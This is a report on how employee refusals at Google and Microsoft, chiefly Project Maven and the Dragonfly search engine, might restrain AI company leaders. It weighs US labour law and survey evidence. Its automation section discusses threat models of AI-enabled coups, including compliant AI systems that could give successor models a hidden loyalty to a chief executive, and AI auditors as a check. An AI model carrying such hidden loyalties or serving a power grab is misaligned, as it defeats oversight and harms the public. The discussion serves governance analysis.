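# Employee refusals at Google and Microsoft as a precedent for staff checks on AI company leaders

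## How employees might restrain a company's leaders

In 2018, after thousands of employees objected, Google said it would not renew its contract for Project Maven, a Pentagon programme that used AI to analyse drone footage. This is still the usual example of technology workers restraining their employer. People cite it to argue that leaders who need many skilled people cannot easily do what those people will not help with, a limit this report calls the staff check. The check matters most at companies that build advanced AI. A chief executive who wanted a model to spy on opponents, or to secretly favour the company's owners, would need engineers to train it that way, others to run it, and all of them to keep quiet. The check therefore works partly because leaders need the work done and partly because they cannot easily hide it from the people who do it.

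### Exit, voice and four ways of acting

The economist Albert Hirschman, in *Exit, Voice, and Loyalty* (1970), distinguished two responses to an organisation that seems to be going wrong: leaving it (exit) and trying to change it (voice). Haydn Belfield's *Activism by the AI Community* (2020) applied this distinction to AI researchers. In practice their choices are finer: they can object inside the company, refuse a task, leak, or resign, and each creates a different problem for management.

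The simplest form of voice is objecting inside the company, whether by signing a petition, asking a hostile question at a staff meeting or speaking privately to a director. This takes up management's time, hurts morale and carries some risk that the dispute becomes public. But employees give up little by objecting, which makes their objections easier to ignore. Management can tell from a thousand signatures how many people object, but learns very little about how many would do anything more. It can respond with a meeting, a statement of principles or silence.

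Work refusal means declining an assigned task on moral grounds while staying in the job. It delays the task for as long as nobody else can or will do it. The obvious response is for management to give the work to a colleague, another company or, increasingly, an AI system. Management can also dismiss the person who refused.

Employees who leak take the dispute to journalists, legislators or customers. One person can do it, and it works even if the company could easily replace that person. How much a leak hurts the company depends on its business. Belfield points out that Google needs the public to keep using its services, whereas Palantir, a data-analysis contractor, relies on a few large clients and is less vulnerable to public opinion. Companies respond to leaks by investigating, restricting access to documents and using non-disclosure agreements, which can bind people after they have left.

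When employees resign, which Hirschman called exit, the company has to replace them and loses what they knew. According to Axios' *AI's talent wars have a loyalty problem* (2026), frequent departures interrupt research projects, unsettle colleagues and leave AI companies paying repeatedly to recruit from the same small circle. Management can often persuade people to stay by paying them more. Garrison Lovely recounts in *AI Worker Power is Near Its Peak*, a May 2026 essay, that when the founders of DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, tried to break away in 2017, Google raised pay and stock awards for them and their staff, and they stayed. Hirschman also observed that the people who leave first tend to be those who would have objected loudest, so resignations can weaken opposition inside the company. A threat to resign avoids this problem, provided that management believes it.

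### Why AI staff had bargaining power

Belfield takes his definition of bargaining power from labour economics, where a side is strong if a breakdown in talks would badly harm its opponent and it could avoid or bear the harm itself. Employees' leverage is the harm they can impose. Belfield attributes the AI community's successes in campaigns from 2013 to 2019 to scarce talent and a shared culture.

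Specialists were so scarce that those with little or no industry experience could make between $300,000 and $500,000 a year, and a company could not carry on with a skeleton crew if they walked out. A shared culture made it easier for researchers to act together. They went to the same few conferences, published in the same places and had already signed the same open letters about autonomous weapons. However, few of them belonged to a union, and non-disclosure agreements were common. Belfield treated staff, alongside management and the government, as a "veto player" in American military AI, meaning a party whose consent any change needed. That holds only while the government has no other supplier, because a veto over one company's contract does not stop the Pentagon from buying the same thing from a competitor.

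This explanation describes the late 2010s, and Belfield expected parts of it to become outdated. Universities were training more researchers, newcomers might not share the older culture, and a shift from research to routine implementation would require less rare skills. In late 2025, *AI Workers, Geopolitics, and Algorithmic Collective Action* (Reis, 2025) noted that resistance among AI workers seemed to have lessened. Top researchers were still scarce, though. Brookings' *Researchers United*, an early 2025 commentary by a venture capitalist, reports one technologist's guess that perhaps 100 people worldwide knew how to make a state-of-the-art model, and pay packages of $5 million a year or more for the best. The commentary concedes that executives still control the budgets and that no single employee may be able to stop a release. If the guess of 100 people is roughly right, a very small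 and very well-paid group had a great deal of leverage.

In November 2023, the board of OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, dismissed the chief executive, Sam Altman. Most of the staff threatened to leave for Microsoft, which had offered them jobs, and within days Altman was back. This was about as powerful a threat to quit as employees can make, because the board could not run the company without them and they had little to lose by leaving. Bayesian Investor's *Should You Honor an AI's Picket Line* (2026) cites the episode as a sign that AI employees can have significant influence on management. I agree, but the staff used that influence to support the chief executive against the board that was supposed to supervise him. Anyone who counts on staff to restrain leaders has to show that they would use the same influence against a leader they like, or one whose success makes them rich.

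### What researchers said they would do

The best-known evidence on whether AI researchers would resist work they oppose is a survey from September and October 2019. *Ethics and Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Zhang, Anderljung and colleagues, 2021) reports the results. The survey went to 3,030 researchers who had published at two leading machine learning conferences, and 524 (17 per cent) answered at least part of it. Each respondent saw two of three military uses of AI and said whether other researchers in their country should work on them. Those opposed then said what they would do if their own organisation took up such work.

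Fifty-eight per cent of respondents strongly opposed lethal autonomous weapons, which select and kill targets without a human decision. Of all respondents, 31 per cent said they would resign or threaten to resign, and 25 per cent said they would speak out publicly, to the media or online. Among the opponents, three quarters said they would avoid the work themselves, and fewer than one in a hundred said they would do nothing. Google's decision not to renew its Maven contract had strong support from 38 per cent of respondents and support from another 21 per cent, while 9 per cent opposed it.

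It is hard to say how many respondents would act on these views in a real dispute, and there are reasons to discount the results heavily. Respondents risked nothing by saying they would resign, and the question combined resigning with threatening to resign. The people who replied were more likely to work at universities than those who did not, and many academics are unlikely to face a weapons contract, though Zhang and colleagues saw no worrying response bias overall. Supporting Google's decision meant approving of something another organisation had already done. Autonomous weapons are the case most likely to provoke a refusal, but a military customer may well ask for something more mundane, and only 6 per cent of respondents were strongly opposed to work on military logistics.

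There is a little evidence about what AI workers have actually done. Belfield cites a small British survey in which 16 per cent of people working in AI said they had left a company over products they thought might harm society, compared with 5 per cent of technology workers in general. This evidence is also self-reported and covers any product at any employer, but it suggests that some AI staff leave on principle. If only a tenth of Zhang's 31 per cent kept their word, about three researchers in a hundred would leave. Most companies could cope with that unless those three were very hard to replace.

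### What US law protects

An American employee who refuses or protests also risks dismissal. Most private-sector employees in the United States work "at will", meaning the employer may dismiss them at any time for any reason the law does not forbid. The main federal exception for collective protest is the National Labor Relations Act, which protects employees who act together for "mutual aid or protection", whether or not they have a union. The National Labor Relations Board (NLRB) enforces the act, and its guide, *Concerted Activity*, gives examples of protected activity that include jointly refusing to work in unsafe conditions, talking openly about pay, and going to the media about workplace problems.

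The National Labor Relations Act may not protect employees who protest what their company sells or to whom. In *Eastex v. NLRB* (1978), the Supreme Court said the act does not cover a protest whose link to employees' interests as employees is too thin. Jacki Silbermann concluded in *Organizing for Morality in High Tech* that the act almost certainly does not cover walkouts and campaigns over the ethics of a company's business, and that employers probably have no duty to bargain over such demands.

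The board's lawyers took the same view in a July 2026 memo, NLRB's *Microsoft Corporation, 19-CA-364190 (Advice closing email)* (2026), which found that Microsoft had lawfully dismissed two employees after they held a protest on company premises against its contracts with Israel. The organisers' petition included one demand about the safety of Palestinian, Arab, Muslim and allied employees, but their invitation led to the petition only through a link to another document. The organisers also argued that the contracts could damage Microsoft's reputation, then its finances and finally their own pay. The lawyers thought this connection to pay was too indirect, and added that attempts to steer a business's general direction or its product fall outside the act even if they have some effect on its finances. Labor Relations Update's *When Is a Protest in the Workplace Not a Workplace Protest* (2026)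 concludes that a workplace demand has to be a real objective of the protest itself.

The position could shift again, because such memos do not bind the board, as Barnes & Thornburg's *Loosening the Reins* (2026) explains, and the views of its lawyers change with the administration. According to Data Center Dynamics' *Google says its employees have no legal right to protest contract decisions*, the lawyers first rejected a claim that Google had illegally fired staff for organising against contracts with the US border agency. In May 2021, after President Biden had replaced the general counsel, they said that Google had "arguably violated" the law. In August 2026, however, the board itself took a narrow view in a case about Black Lives Matter clothing at Whole Foods. Morgan Lewis' *NLRB Holds Whole Foods Lawfully Prohibited Employees from Wearing 'Black Lives Matter'* (2026) reports that the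 board held that the act did not cover the message because nobody had shown that employees wore it to improve their working conditions. Leakers also risk dismissal. The memo that Barnes & Thornburg discuss approved the firing of an employee who had posted a link to a confidential internal meeting, even though a password protected it.

For now, this act gives little protection to an engineer who turns down a task because of who the customer is, so the engineer mostly has to rely on being hard to replace. A contract could give more protection, and staff at Google DeepMind in Britain who voted in 2026 to unionise want an individual right to refuse work on moral grounds.

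### The argument that automation removes the check

AI company employees may not stay hard to replace. Several writers argue that automating AI research would end the staff check, because AI systems would do the research and engineering for which companies now need skilled employees. Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), a report on how a small group might use AI to seize power, makes this argument most fully.

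The idea that employees could restrain a company's leaders starts from the premise that leaders depend on other people. Even dictators need soldiers and officials. 80,000 Hours' *Extreme power concentration* gives the example of the Manhattan Project, which employed 130,000 people at its peak, and argues that anyone running a large undertaking has to persuade the workforce that the project is at least acceptable.

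The argument also depends on some of those people resisting a bad order. Forethought calls human reluctance to follow unethical or illegal orders a crucial check on power throughout history. But a large workforce restrains its leaders only if enough employees know what their work is for. The Manhattan Project is an awkward example for this part of the argument, because most of its workers did not know they were building a bomb.

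The next premise is that AI systems will be able to do the staff's work. This was a forecast in 2025 but can now be partly measured. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), published in September, reports that by mid-August its research organisation was using 3.1 eight-hour days of work by AI agents for every day of human work. The company says it has reached its goal of an automated "research intern", which can carry out well-defined tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days. It aims for an automated researcher by March 2028. The 3.1 figure is based on running time, which is a poor measure of how many people an agent could replace. OpenAI's staff also still set the priorities, and more than half of the successful tasks in the four-to-eight-hour range needed at least one human intervention. Still, before June the agents' total running time had been less than the human total.

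Companies must also choose to replace researchers with AI systems, and they could have ordinary business reasons to do so. Researchers are expensive, and once a system does their work well, keeping a person involved slows it down. A company that keeps its researchers involved out of loyalty or caution may fall behind one that does not. Even if a company dismisses no one, staff who no longer work on anything important lose their leverage and much of their knowledge of what the company is doing.

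The premise most open to dispute is the last one, that AI systems will comply where employees would have refused. Forethought imagines a company that replaces its senior engineers with an AI system trained to follow any legal instruction. Some engineers ask for ethical limits as well, but management replies that these would harm productivity. The finished system will then do things that are legal but unethical, such as giving the next generation of models a hidden loyalty to the chief executive. Forethought grants that AI systems will not be slavishly loyal by default. A model trained to refuse such requests would provide some of the check that staff provide, but it could not defend its refusal as a workforce can. Bayesian Investor observes that a company can restore an uncooperative system from backups, and that today's AI instances coordinate too poorly to organise a strike.

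If all these premises hold, leaders can do without their staff both as workers and as witnesses. Staff would begin to lose leverage well before full automation. *AI Safety Has 12 Months Left*, a 2026 essay, argues that a threat to leave works only if leaving creates a problem the company cannot solve by other means. Lovely thinks that staff leverage is near its peak, and that employees should consider how to use it while they have it. He expects full automation of AI research to come later than 2026, the year some had predicted. He also thinks staff can sway a decision about a Pentagon contract, but does not expect them to turn their employers away from automation, which would make them dispensable.

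As AI automates more of the work, the remaining staff may matter more for a time. OpenAI expects the tasks that are hardest to automate to take up a growing share of researchers' effort and become the bottlenecks. Someone who controls a bottleneck can hold up far more by refusing than an ordinary engineer can today. A company may even want to hire more people while AI makes each of them more productive. But a small group is easier to select for loyalty, pay off or frighten than a large one, and it contains fewer people who might talk. The staff as a whole could therefore become less able to restrain the company's leaders, even if each employee had more leverage.

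Another reply is to have AI systems do some of the checking. They could review more code and logs than any human team could read, and Forethought proposes setting them up to alert independent parties if anyone asks for help with a coup. It also recommends that employees keep their influence over AI development even after the company could replace them. But the leaders under scrutiny would normally decide what the AI auditors look for and who receives their reports. AI auditors can therefore substitute for reluctant engineers only if someone outside the company has a say in how the auditors work. Forethought accepts that a powerful leader could remove many such safeguards, and puts more trust in those that no leader can withdraw alone, such as government oversight and technically enforced terms of service.

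## Google and Project Maven, 2017–2019

The Pentagon set up Project Maven in April 2017 because its drones were recording far more video than its analysts could watch. Colonel Drew Cukor, the Marine officer who ran the project, wanted Google above any other supplier. Katrina Manson, a reporter who wrote the 2026 history *Project Maven*, says in *Project Maven and the Age of AI Warfare* (Hendrix, 2026) that Cukor got no reply from DeepMind and made no progress with Google Brain, another of the company's AI research groups. He then tried Google Cloud, which rents out computing power and was looking for customers.

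Google won the work in September 2017 as a subcontractor to ECS Federal, a Virginia company, which kept Google's name out of the news. In emails published in The Intercept's *Leaked Emails Show Google Expected Lucrative Military Drone AI Work to Grow* (2018), Aileen Black of Google's defence sales team told colleagues that the contract barred press releases without mutual consent. She expected the news to get out eventually and suggested that Google announce it on its own terms, but Google never did. Most staff outside the cloud division learned of the contract only in February 2018.

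### What the software did

Google gave the Pentagon access to TensorFlow, its open-source machine learning software, and helped build a system that picked out objects in drone video. Conger and Cameron report in *Google Is Helping the Pentagon Build AI for Drones* that Maven's initial goal was to detect up to 38 categories of object, including vehicles, and that the system let the military track people as they came and went. A Google spokesperson told them that the technology flagged images for a person to review and was "for non-offensive uses only". The software did not aim or fire weapons, but by helping an analyst find a truck or a person faster, it could also help someone else strike faster, which worried many employees.

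The employees' suspicions were well founded. Manson says her reporting shows that Maven was intended for targeting, although Pentagon officials said publicly at the time that it had nothing to do with it. Robert Work, the deputy defence secretary who approved the project, told her that he had always seen AI as a route to autonomy, including systems that could identify targets and match them with weapons. Besides the detection software, Cukor hoped that Google would supply a map display, which Manson describes as "a kind of Google Earth for war". Google's managers may not have known all of this when they reassured their staff.

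### Nine engineers and the air gap

Several senior engineers objected to Maven privately before most of the company had heard of it, according to *Inside Google's Civil War* (Kowitt, 2019), which draws on interviews with 32 current and former employees. In early 2018, nine engineers in the cloud division went further and refused to build an "air gap" that their superiors wanted, a security feature that physically separates one customer's computers from everyone else's. The air gap was not part of Maven, but government agencies with sensitive data often want one. Amazon and Microsoft already had the certificates needed to hold such data, and Google did not.

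Bloomberg News' *Google engineers refused to build security tool to win military contracts* (2018) reports that the nine engineers were not persuaded that Google should help the government wage war. After hearing their objections, Urs Hölzle, Google's top technical executive, said the company would postpone the feature, according to one person with knowledge of the dispute. Another person said only that the engineers had reduced its scope. In both accounts, the engineers won a concession on a feature that mattered to Google's hopes of winning large military contracts.

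It is less clear that the nine engineers won because they were hard to replace. Bloomberg News points out that an air gap is not very hard to build and that Google could easily have found other engineers to do it. By June nobody outside the company could tell whether Google had dropped the air gap or still planned to build it. The refusal seems to have mattered more for its effect on colleagues, who admired the "Group of Nine" for showing that some people would do more than sign a letter. Current and former employees told Bloomberg News that the refusal was a catalyst for the larger protests over Maven.

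### The protest

In February 2018 an employee wrote an unauthorised post about Maven on Google's internal social network, and on 6 March Gizmodo broke the story. At a staff meeting that month, a woman who had left the Defense Department to avoid working on military technology asked how she could tell management that this was not acceptable. Sergey Brin, a Google co-founder, replied that being able to ask the question was itself a powerful voice. Management also held three town halls on the ethics of AI. The organisers made sure that someone asked about Maven at every weekly staff meeting, and they counted the people who quit over it.

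They also wrote to Sundar Pichai, the chief executive, demanding that Google cancel the project immediately and that it adopt and enforce a public policy that neither it nor its contractors would ever build "warfare technology" (letter reposted by South Asia Citizens Wire, 2018). About 3,100 employees had signed by the time the New York Times published the letter in April. The total later passed 4,000, or roughly 5 per cent of full-time staff, and Kowitt puts the final count at nearly 5,000.

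Academics joined the protest in May with their own open letter. It had more than 90 signatories at its launch, according to Stanford CIS's *Google Employees Resign in Protest Against Pentagon Contract*, which names three of the letter's authors, including Lilly Irani, a former Google employee. More than 1,000 academics eventually signed, according to Castelino's *Google Renounces AI Work on Weapons* (2018). Unlike the employees, they also asked Google to promise not to put the personal data it collects to military use.

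About a dozen employees resigned. Tyler Breisacher, a software developer who left in April, complained of poor communication about the contract as well as about how the military was using Google's software. Laura Nolan, an engineer in Ireland, quit because her work would have enabled later stages of Maven.

On 1 June Diane Greene, the head of Google Cloud, told her staff that Google would not renew the contract when it expired in March 2019. Bloomberg News' *Google petition threatens Pentagon cloud contracts* (2018) reports that the organisers sent a celebratory email to everyone who had signed the letter, saying that Greene had also ruled out similar Pentagon contracts. People familiar with the announcement told The Intercept that Google had not committed to forgoing other military work involving AI.

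### The AI Principles

Six days later Google published its AI Principles. In them Google set out seven objectives, such as being socially beneficial and accountable to people, and four kinds of AI it would not build:

- technology likely to cause overall harm, unless the benefits substantially outweighed the risks
- weapons, and other technology whose "principal purpose or implementation" is to injure people or directly facilitate injury
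- surveillance tools that violate internationally accepted norms
- technology whose purpose contravenes widely accepted principles of international law and human rights

The employees had asked Google never to build warfare technology. Google made a narrower promise, which might not have ruled out Maven. Google had always said that the software's purpose was to label objects for human review, and by that description its principal purpose was not to injure anyone. Google also said it would keep working with the military on cybersecurity, training, recruitment, veterans' healthcare, and search and rescue. The company itself would decide what counted as a weapon or an accepted norm. Google removed the weapons pledge in February 2025.

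### What leaving cost Google

Alphabet, Google's parent company, had revenue of about $111 billion in 2017. Greene told staff that the Maven contract was worth $9 million, which Alphabet took in every 43 minutes. In an internal email from September 2017, Black put Google's share at $15 million over 18 months, or about 71 minutes of revenue. She also expected spending to reach $250 million a year as the programme grew. The Intercept read this as Google's expected revenue, but Black may have meant the whole programme's budget. Even if Google had received all of it, the money would have equalled 0.23 per cent of Alphabet's 2017 revenue.

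On 8 June Greene admitted to staff that the $9 million figure was wrong. She said she had not corrected it earlier because the correction would have leaked and led to more press coverage.

Google's executives wanted Maven mainly because it could lead to bigger contracts. Black wrote that the Pentagon was speeding up Google's security certification, which she called "priceless", and she linked Maven to the Pentagon's plan to move its data to the cloud. That plan became the Joint Enterprise Defense Infrastructure (JEDI) contract, worth up to $10 billion over ten years. At its full value, the contract would have averaged $1 billion a year, about 0.9 per cent of Alphabet's 2017 revenue. It would have mattered much more to Google's cloud business, which trailed those of Amazon and Microsoft.

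Google withdrew from the JEDI competition in October 2018, four days before bids were due. The Spokesman-Review's *Google bows out of Pentagon's $10 billion cloud-computing race* quotes the company as saying it withdrew because it could not be sure the work would fit its AI Principles and because parts of the contract required government certifications it lacked. Google also complained that the Pentagon meant to choose a single supplier, and said it would have bid for portions of the work if several companies could share it. This is compatible with the ethical reason, since Google could have picked portions that raised no objection, but it also suggests that some of the problem was commercial.

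The protest does not fully explain why Google missed out on JEDI. Bloomberg News described Google as a long shot even before employees objected, because it had less experience than its rivals with the older systems that government agencies use. The nine engineers may have worsened the shortage of certifications by delaying the air gap, but Google was already behind when they refused. The dispute did hurt Google's standing with the customer. In April 2018 a senior defence official described the company's internal ambivalence as "baggage" that made it a less attractive partner.

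### Why management gave way

According to Engadget's *Google reportedly won't renew its controversial military AI contract* (2018), Greene told staff that one reason for not renewing the contract was that the backlash had been bad for the company. Google's managers had feared this before anyone signed a petition. In September 2017 Fei-Fei Li, the chief scientist of Google Cloud, warned colleagues that the contract would be "red meat to the media" and urged them to protect the company's positive image. The employees' letter later made the same argument about Google's reputation, after the bad press had begun.

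Employees and journalists produced that press coverage together. *Corporate Governance of Artificial Intelligence in the Public Interest*, a 2021 survey by Peter Cihon, Jonas Schuett and Seth Baum, uses Maven as one of its main examples of what different groups can achieve when they act together. Staff told reporters what Google was doing, and reporters told staff things that management had not, including the real size of the contract. There was hardly any other way to find out. The Intercept (2019) requested the Pentagon's records on Google's part in Maven under the Freedom of Information Act, but the Pentagon withheld all 5,000 pages it found.

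The leaked emails about the contract's value probably came too late to change the decision. The Intercept published them on 31 May, the day before Greene's announcement. Google had already told the New York Times that week that its new principles would rule out AI in weaponry.

There is less evidence that Google gave way because it could not get the work done. The engineers who refused to build the air gap were not refusing to work on Maven, and Google continued with Maven for nine months after promising to leave. A dozen resignations from a workforce of about 80,000 would not have stopped the project either, unless those people were unusually hard to replace. More employees signed the petition, but about 95 per cent did not, and management put up with it for about two months.

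A few senior researchers may have counted for more than the thousands of employees who signed the petition. Pichai later said, "We don't run the company by referendum", and that he had listened to the people actually building AI. He had reason to play down the petition, since admitting that it had worked would have encouraged another. But his account is plausible. Jeff Dean, Google's head of AI, had reservations about using AI in autonomous weapons, and Greene (2018) wrote in *Incorporating Google's AI Principles into Google Cloud* that leading AI researchers had helped to guide the principles. This fits Belfield's view that AI staff had leverage because specialists were scarce.

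A fear of losing recruits could also explain it, although there is little direct evidence for this. In Google's 2018 staff survey, confidence in Pichai and his team fell by 18 percentage points to 74 per cent, but Google had several other disputes with its employees that year.

The most likely explanation is that bad publicity threatened Google's reputation, which was worth far more to it than the contract, and that unhappy specialists made the threat more serious. The small sum at stake made it easier to back down. Maven is therefore good evidence that employees can stop a company from renewing a minor contract that embarrasses it, but much weaker evidence that they could stop something its main business depends on.

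### What Google still did

The employees had asked Google to cancel the project immediately. Greene refused, writing that Google Cloud "honors its contracts", and promised only that there would be no follow-on work for Maven.

In March 2019, as the contract was ending, Kent Walker, Google's senior vice president for global affairs, told staff in an email obtained by The Intercept that another technology company would take over. The company, which he did not name, would run some of the Maven workloads on Google's basic cloud computing service. Google would stop developing the image recognition but could still supply computing power for it. Google's internal ethics reviewers had approved the arrangement. The AI Principles allowed for it because Google had promised to consider, among other factors, whether it was supplying general-purpose tools or building something custom.

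Google also made the next protest harder to organise. Laura Nolan, the engineer who resigned over Maven, told Fortune that the company had cracked down on internal communication and closed many mailing lists and its internal social network. She saw this as a lesson Google had learned from the dispute (Beatrice Nolan, 2026, *Employee revolt once forced Google to back off on military contracts*). Employees had first found out about Maven through the mailing lists and social network.

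### Maven after Google

Google's algorithms stayed in use after Google left. In *How the U.S. Military Learned to Embrace AI Warfare*, a review of Manson's book, Kraus (2026) recounts that the algorithms supported operations in Afghanistan until the contract ended in 2019. Another company then maintained them until Apple bought it in early 2020 and stopped its work on Maven.

Cukor turned to Palantir for the map display. He had known the company since about 2009 and had helped bring its software to American forces in Afghanistan in 2011. Palantir built a pilot version over about six months, in competition with other firms. The pilot became the Maven Smart System, which combines intelligence from many sources and shows commanders possible targets. Palantir's business with the Pentagon had seemed to be winding down, and one member of the Maven team told Manson that the project "brought Palantir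 back to life". Microsoft and Amazon were also willing to do work that Google had given up.

An Army corps began testing the system for targeting in 2020. After Russia invaded Ukraine in 2022, the same corps used it to pass the locations of possible targets to Ukrainian forces, including 267 on the busiest day. In 2026 the American military used it in the war against Iran and reportedly in the capture of Venezuela's president. By April, US Central Command said it had struck more than 12,000 targets in Iran, a thousand of them in the first 24 hours. Manson cautions that AI may not be the reason for that pace, though commanders have said that AI tools cut some tasks from days or hours to seconds.

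Google's exit may still have delayed the programme. Kraus calls it a major setback, and Cukor lost the supplier he had wanted most. During the withdrawal from Kabul in 2021, an American drone strike killed ten Afghan civilians. One member of the Maven team later blamed the delay for their deaths, arguing that Maven's software would have saved them if the military had deployed it sooner. If he is right, the protest did serious harm that its supporters rarely consider. But he had an interest in defending the project, and nobody can know whether the software would have recognised those people as civilians or whether anyone would have acted on the warning.

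The evidence against a long delay is stronger. Maven spread to more than 60 sites during 2018, the year of the protest, and a month after the news broke, the Pentagon gave it another $100 million. The programme's worst problems had little to do with Google's departure. In Somalia, where Maven first went into the field, special forces found the software so useless that they disconnected it. Even after it began to prove useful, more than half of its detections were wrong. It was also hard to connect to older military computers, and Manson says that it stayed unreliable for years. Losing Google may have delayed Maven by some months while Palantir built a replacement for the display, but there is little evidence that the delay lasted years.

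Before Greene's announcement, Shane, Metz and Wakabayashi (2018) predicted in *How a Pentagon Contract Became an Identity Crisis for Google* that the Pentagon was unlikely to give up on AI if Google left. Replacing Google also changed the kind of company that Maven relied on. Palantir had sued the Army in 2016 to win more military business and, as Belfield noted, has less to fear from the public than Google does. Its employees would have found it much harder to win the same concession.

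## Google's censored search engine and Microsoft's government contracts, 2018–2019

Two months after Google promised to leave Maven, its employees learned of another secret project, Dragonfly, a censored search engine for China that mattered far more to management. Google had run a censored search engine there from 2006 until 2010, when it withdrew, citing limits on free speech and the hacking of Gmail accounts. In 2016 Sundar Pichai and a few other executives began to discuss returning to the country, which has more than 800 million internet users. Engineers started on a Dragonfly prototype in early 2017.

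### What Dragonfly would have blocked and recorded

Dragonfly was a search app for Android phones and iPhones. The Intercept's *Google Shut Out Privacy and Security Teams From Secret China Project* (2018) describes a blacklist of thousands of words and phrases, including "human rights", "student protest" and "Nobel Prize". Searches for these terms would return no results. The app would also drop banned websites, such as Wikipedia and the BBC, from the results of other searches.

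The Intercept (2018) reported on an internal memo by an engineer whom Google had asked to work on the app. According to the memo, users would have to log in, and Google would link their searches to their phone numbers and store their locations and the links they clicked. A Chinese partner company would have "unilateral access" to this data and could add to the blacklist. The Chinese authorities can obtain data that companies hold in China, so a search for a forbidden subject could have led to an interrogation.

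Hardly anyone at Google knew about Dragonfly, its censored search engine project. Gallagher (2018), in *Leadership of Google's Dragonfly Project*, estimates that about 300 of the company's 88,000 employees worked on it. Executives often avoided taking notes at meetings, kept the teams apart and warned some staff that they could lose their jobs for discussing the project with outsiders. The project stayed secret for more than 18 months, until The Intercept revealed it on 1 August 2018.

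Dragonfly, Google's censored search engine, weakens the idea that leaders would struggle to hide a project from the people who work on it. Only 300 people at Google needed to know about it, and other employees may have contributed unknowingly. Jack Poulson, a research scientist, worked on how Google's search engine handled queries from other countries. His improvements could have gone into Dragonfly without his knowledge, leaving him no chance to refuse.

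### Petitions, resignations and a strike fund

When the news broke, an employee wrote on an internal forum that they had already asked to leave Dragonfly because it made them uncomfortable, and that a teammate had decided to quit largely because of it, according to The Intercept's *Google Struggles to Contain Employee Uproar Over China Censorship Plans* (2018). Nothing suggests that either departure slowed the work, and in late July managers were still telling the team to have the app ready to launch within weeks.

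About 1,400 employees signed a letter to management that August. They called Dragonfly a serious moral problem but did not ask Google to cancel it. They wanted a say in how the company made such decisions. Gizmodo's *Here's the Letter 1,400 Google Workers Sent Leadership* reproduces their four demands:

- an ethics review that included representatives of ordinary employees
- ombudspeople whom staff would help to choose
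- enough openness for each employee to make an ethical choice about what to work on
- published ethical assessments of Dragonfly, Maven and the air gap

Pichai told a staff meeting on 16 August that Google was "not close to launching a search product in China" (Conger and Wakabayashi, 2018, *Google employees demand transparency over secret work on censored search engine*). He and Sergey Brin stopped taking questions about Dragonfly when they saw their answers appear on Twitter. Some employees supported the project, arguing that a boycott of China would change nothing there.

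Poulson resigned, and his last day was 31 August. He told The Intercept (2018) that Dragonfly broke the promise in the AI Principles not to build technology that contravenes human rights. Colleagues had urged him to wait in case management changed its mind, but he thought a resignation could influence a decision only while it was still open. He believed about five people had resigned over the project and was surprised there were not more. He became more useful to the campaign after he left, because he could speak under his own name. In September he told US senators that some employees may have "actively subverted" the privacy review, The Intercept (2018) reported.

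The organisers had hoped to settle the matter inside the company, but executives would not answer their questions. Eleven employees published a letter on 27 November calling on Google to cancel Dragonfly, the same day Amnesty International held protests outside Google offices. The Intercept's *Hundreds of Google Employees Tell Bosses to Cancel Censored Search* (2018) counted 445 signatures by the next afternoon, including those of two directors and 36 managers. The total later passed 700, about half the number who had signed the August letter. Many people had signed that letter anonymously, whereas the November letter made signatories' names visible to the public and their managers.

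Two days later Liz Fong-Jones, an engineer who had also helped organise the Maven protest, proposed a strike fund and offered to match the first $100,000. The Verge's *Google employees raise more than $200,000 in pledges for strike fund* (2018) reports that 19 current and two former employees soon pledged $115,000. The fund was partly meant to protect colleagues on H-1B work visas, who can lose the right to stay in the United States if they lose their jobs. Fong-Jones said staff should strike if management pressed the privacy and security teams to approve Dragonfly. The pledges were not binding, and the strike never took place. Fong-Jones resigned in early 2019.

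### The dispute with the privacy reviewers

Google's privacy, security and legal staff review every new product before launch. Yonatan Zunger, an engineer with 14 years at the company, began Dragonfly's privacy review in January 2017. He told The Intercept that Scott Beaumont, Google's head of operations in China, wanted the review to be a formality. When Beaumont heard what the reviewers planned to examine, he replied, "I don't know if I want you asking those questions." Three other people who had worked on Dragonfly supported Zunger's account.

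The six to eight reviewers carried on and wrote a report warning that in China Google would find it hard or impossible to challenge government demands for data, or even to tell users about them. Zunger expected to present it to Pichai, but nobody told him or the security staff about the meeting, which took place without them in June 2017. He left soon afterwards for another job. Google denied his account and said privacy reviews were "non-negotiable", according to the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *Some Google staff members collect money for strike fund*.

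The reviewers had more success a year later, in a dispute over data. Google owned 265.com, a Chinese web directory that passed its visitors' searches on to Baidu, China's leading search engine. Dragonfly's engineers collected those searches, looked up which websites Google would show for them, and tested whether China's internet filters blocked those sites. This gave them a list of thousands of sites to remove. Google's rules required the privacy team to review this use of people's searches, but the team learned of it only from The Intercept's reporting in August 2018.

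The Intercept's *Google's Secret China Project "Effectively Ended" After Internal Confrontation* (2018) reports that the privacy staff confronted the executives in charge and that, after a series of discussions, the engineers could no longer use the data. They had to use Chinese-language searches from countries such as the United States and Malaysia instead, which did not accurately reflect what people in China search for. By mid-December Google had moved several groups of engineers to other work. Two people familiar with the plans said the dispute had effectively ended Dragonfly.

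### What stopped Dragonfly

Others besides the reviewers were also putting pressure on Google. Fourteen human rights groups had condemned Dragonfly in August, senators from both parties had called it "deeply troubling", and Vice President Mike Pence had demanded that Google end it. On 11 December Pichai told Congress that Google had no plans "right now" to launch in China. The same day, rights groups published another letter, Citizen Lab's *Open Letter* (2018), which backed the employees who had spoken out. So much happened within a few weeks that the dates alone cannot show what changed management's mind.

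Of these pressures, only the privacy dispute is known to have taken away something the engineers needed. But executives had sidelined the privacy reviewers in 2017, when Dragonfly was secret. If they had overruled the reviewers in late 2018, they would have had to defend a breach of Google's own rules to Congress and the press. The leak therefore probably had the most effect, because the privacy team learned about the data from it and became harder to ignore.

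The petitions seem to have had a smaller effect. Work continued for about three months after 1,400 people signed the first one, and there is no sign that Dragonfly ran short of willing engineers. But the protesters helped keep the story in the news, and former employees gave politicians evidence they could not have found themselves. The human rights groups added publicity, though Google's reviewers had already raised many of the same concerns. It is hard to tell how much Congress mattered, but unlike Google's staff, it could make Pichai answer questions in public.

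Dragonfly might have stalled without any of this. Google needed Beijing's approval, and managers had told the team that the US–China trade war was the main obstacle. Beaumont feared that the leak had ruined the chance of an early launch. Dragonfly is still good evidence that a small group of reviewers can stop a project that needs their approval if the public is watching.

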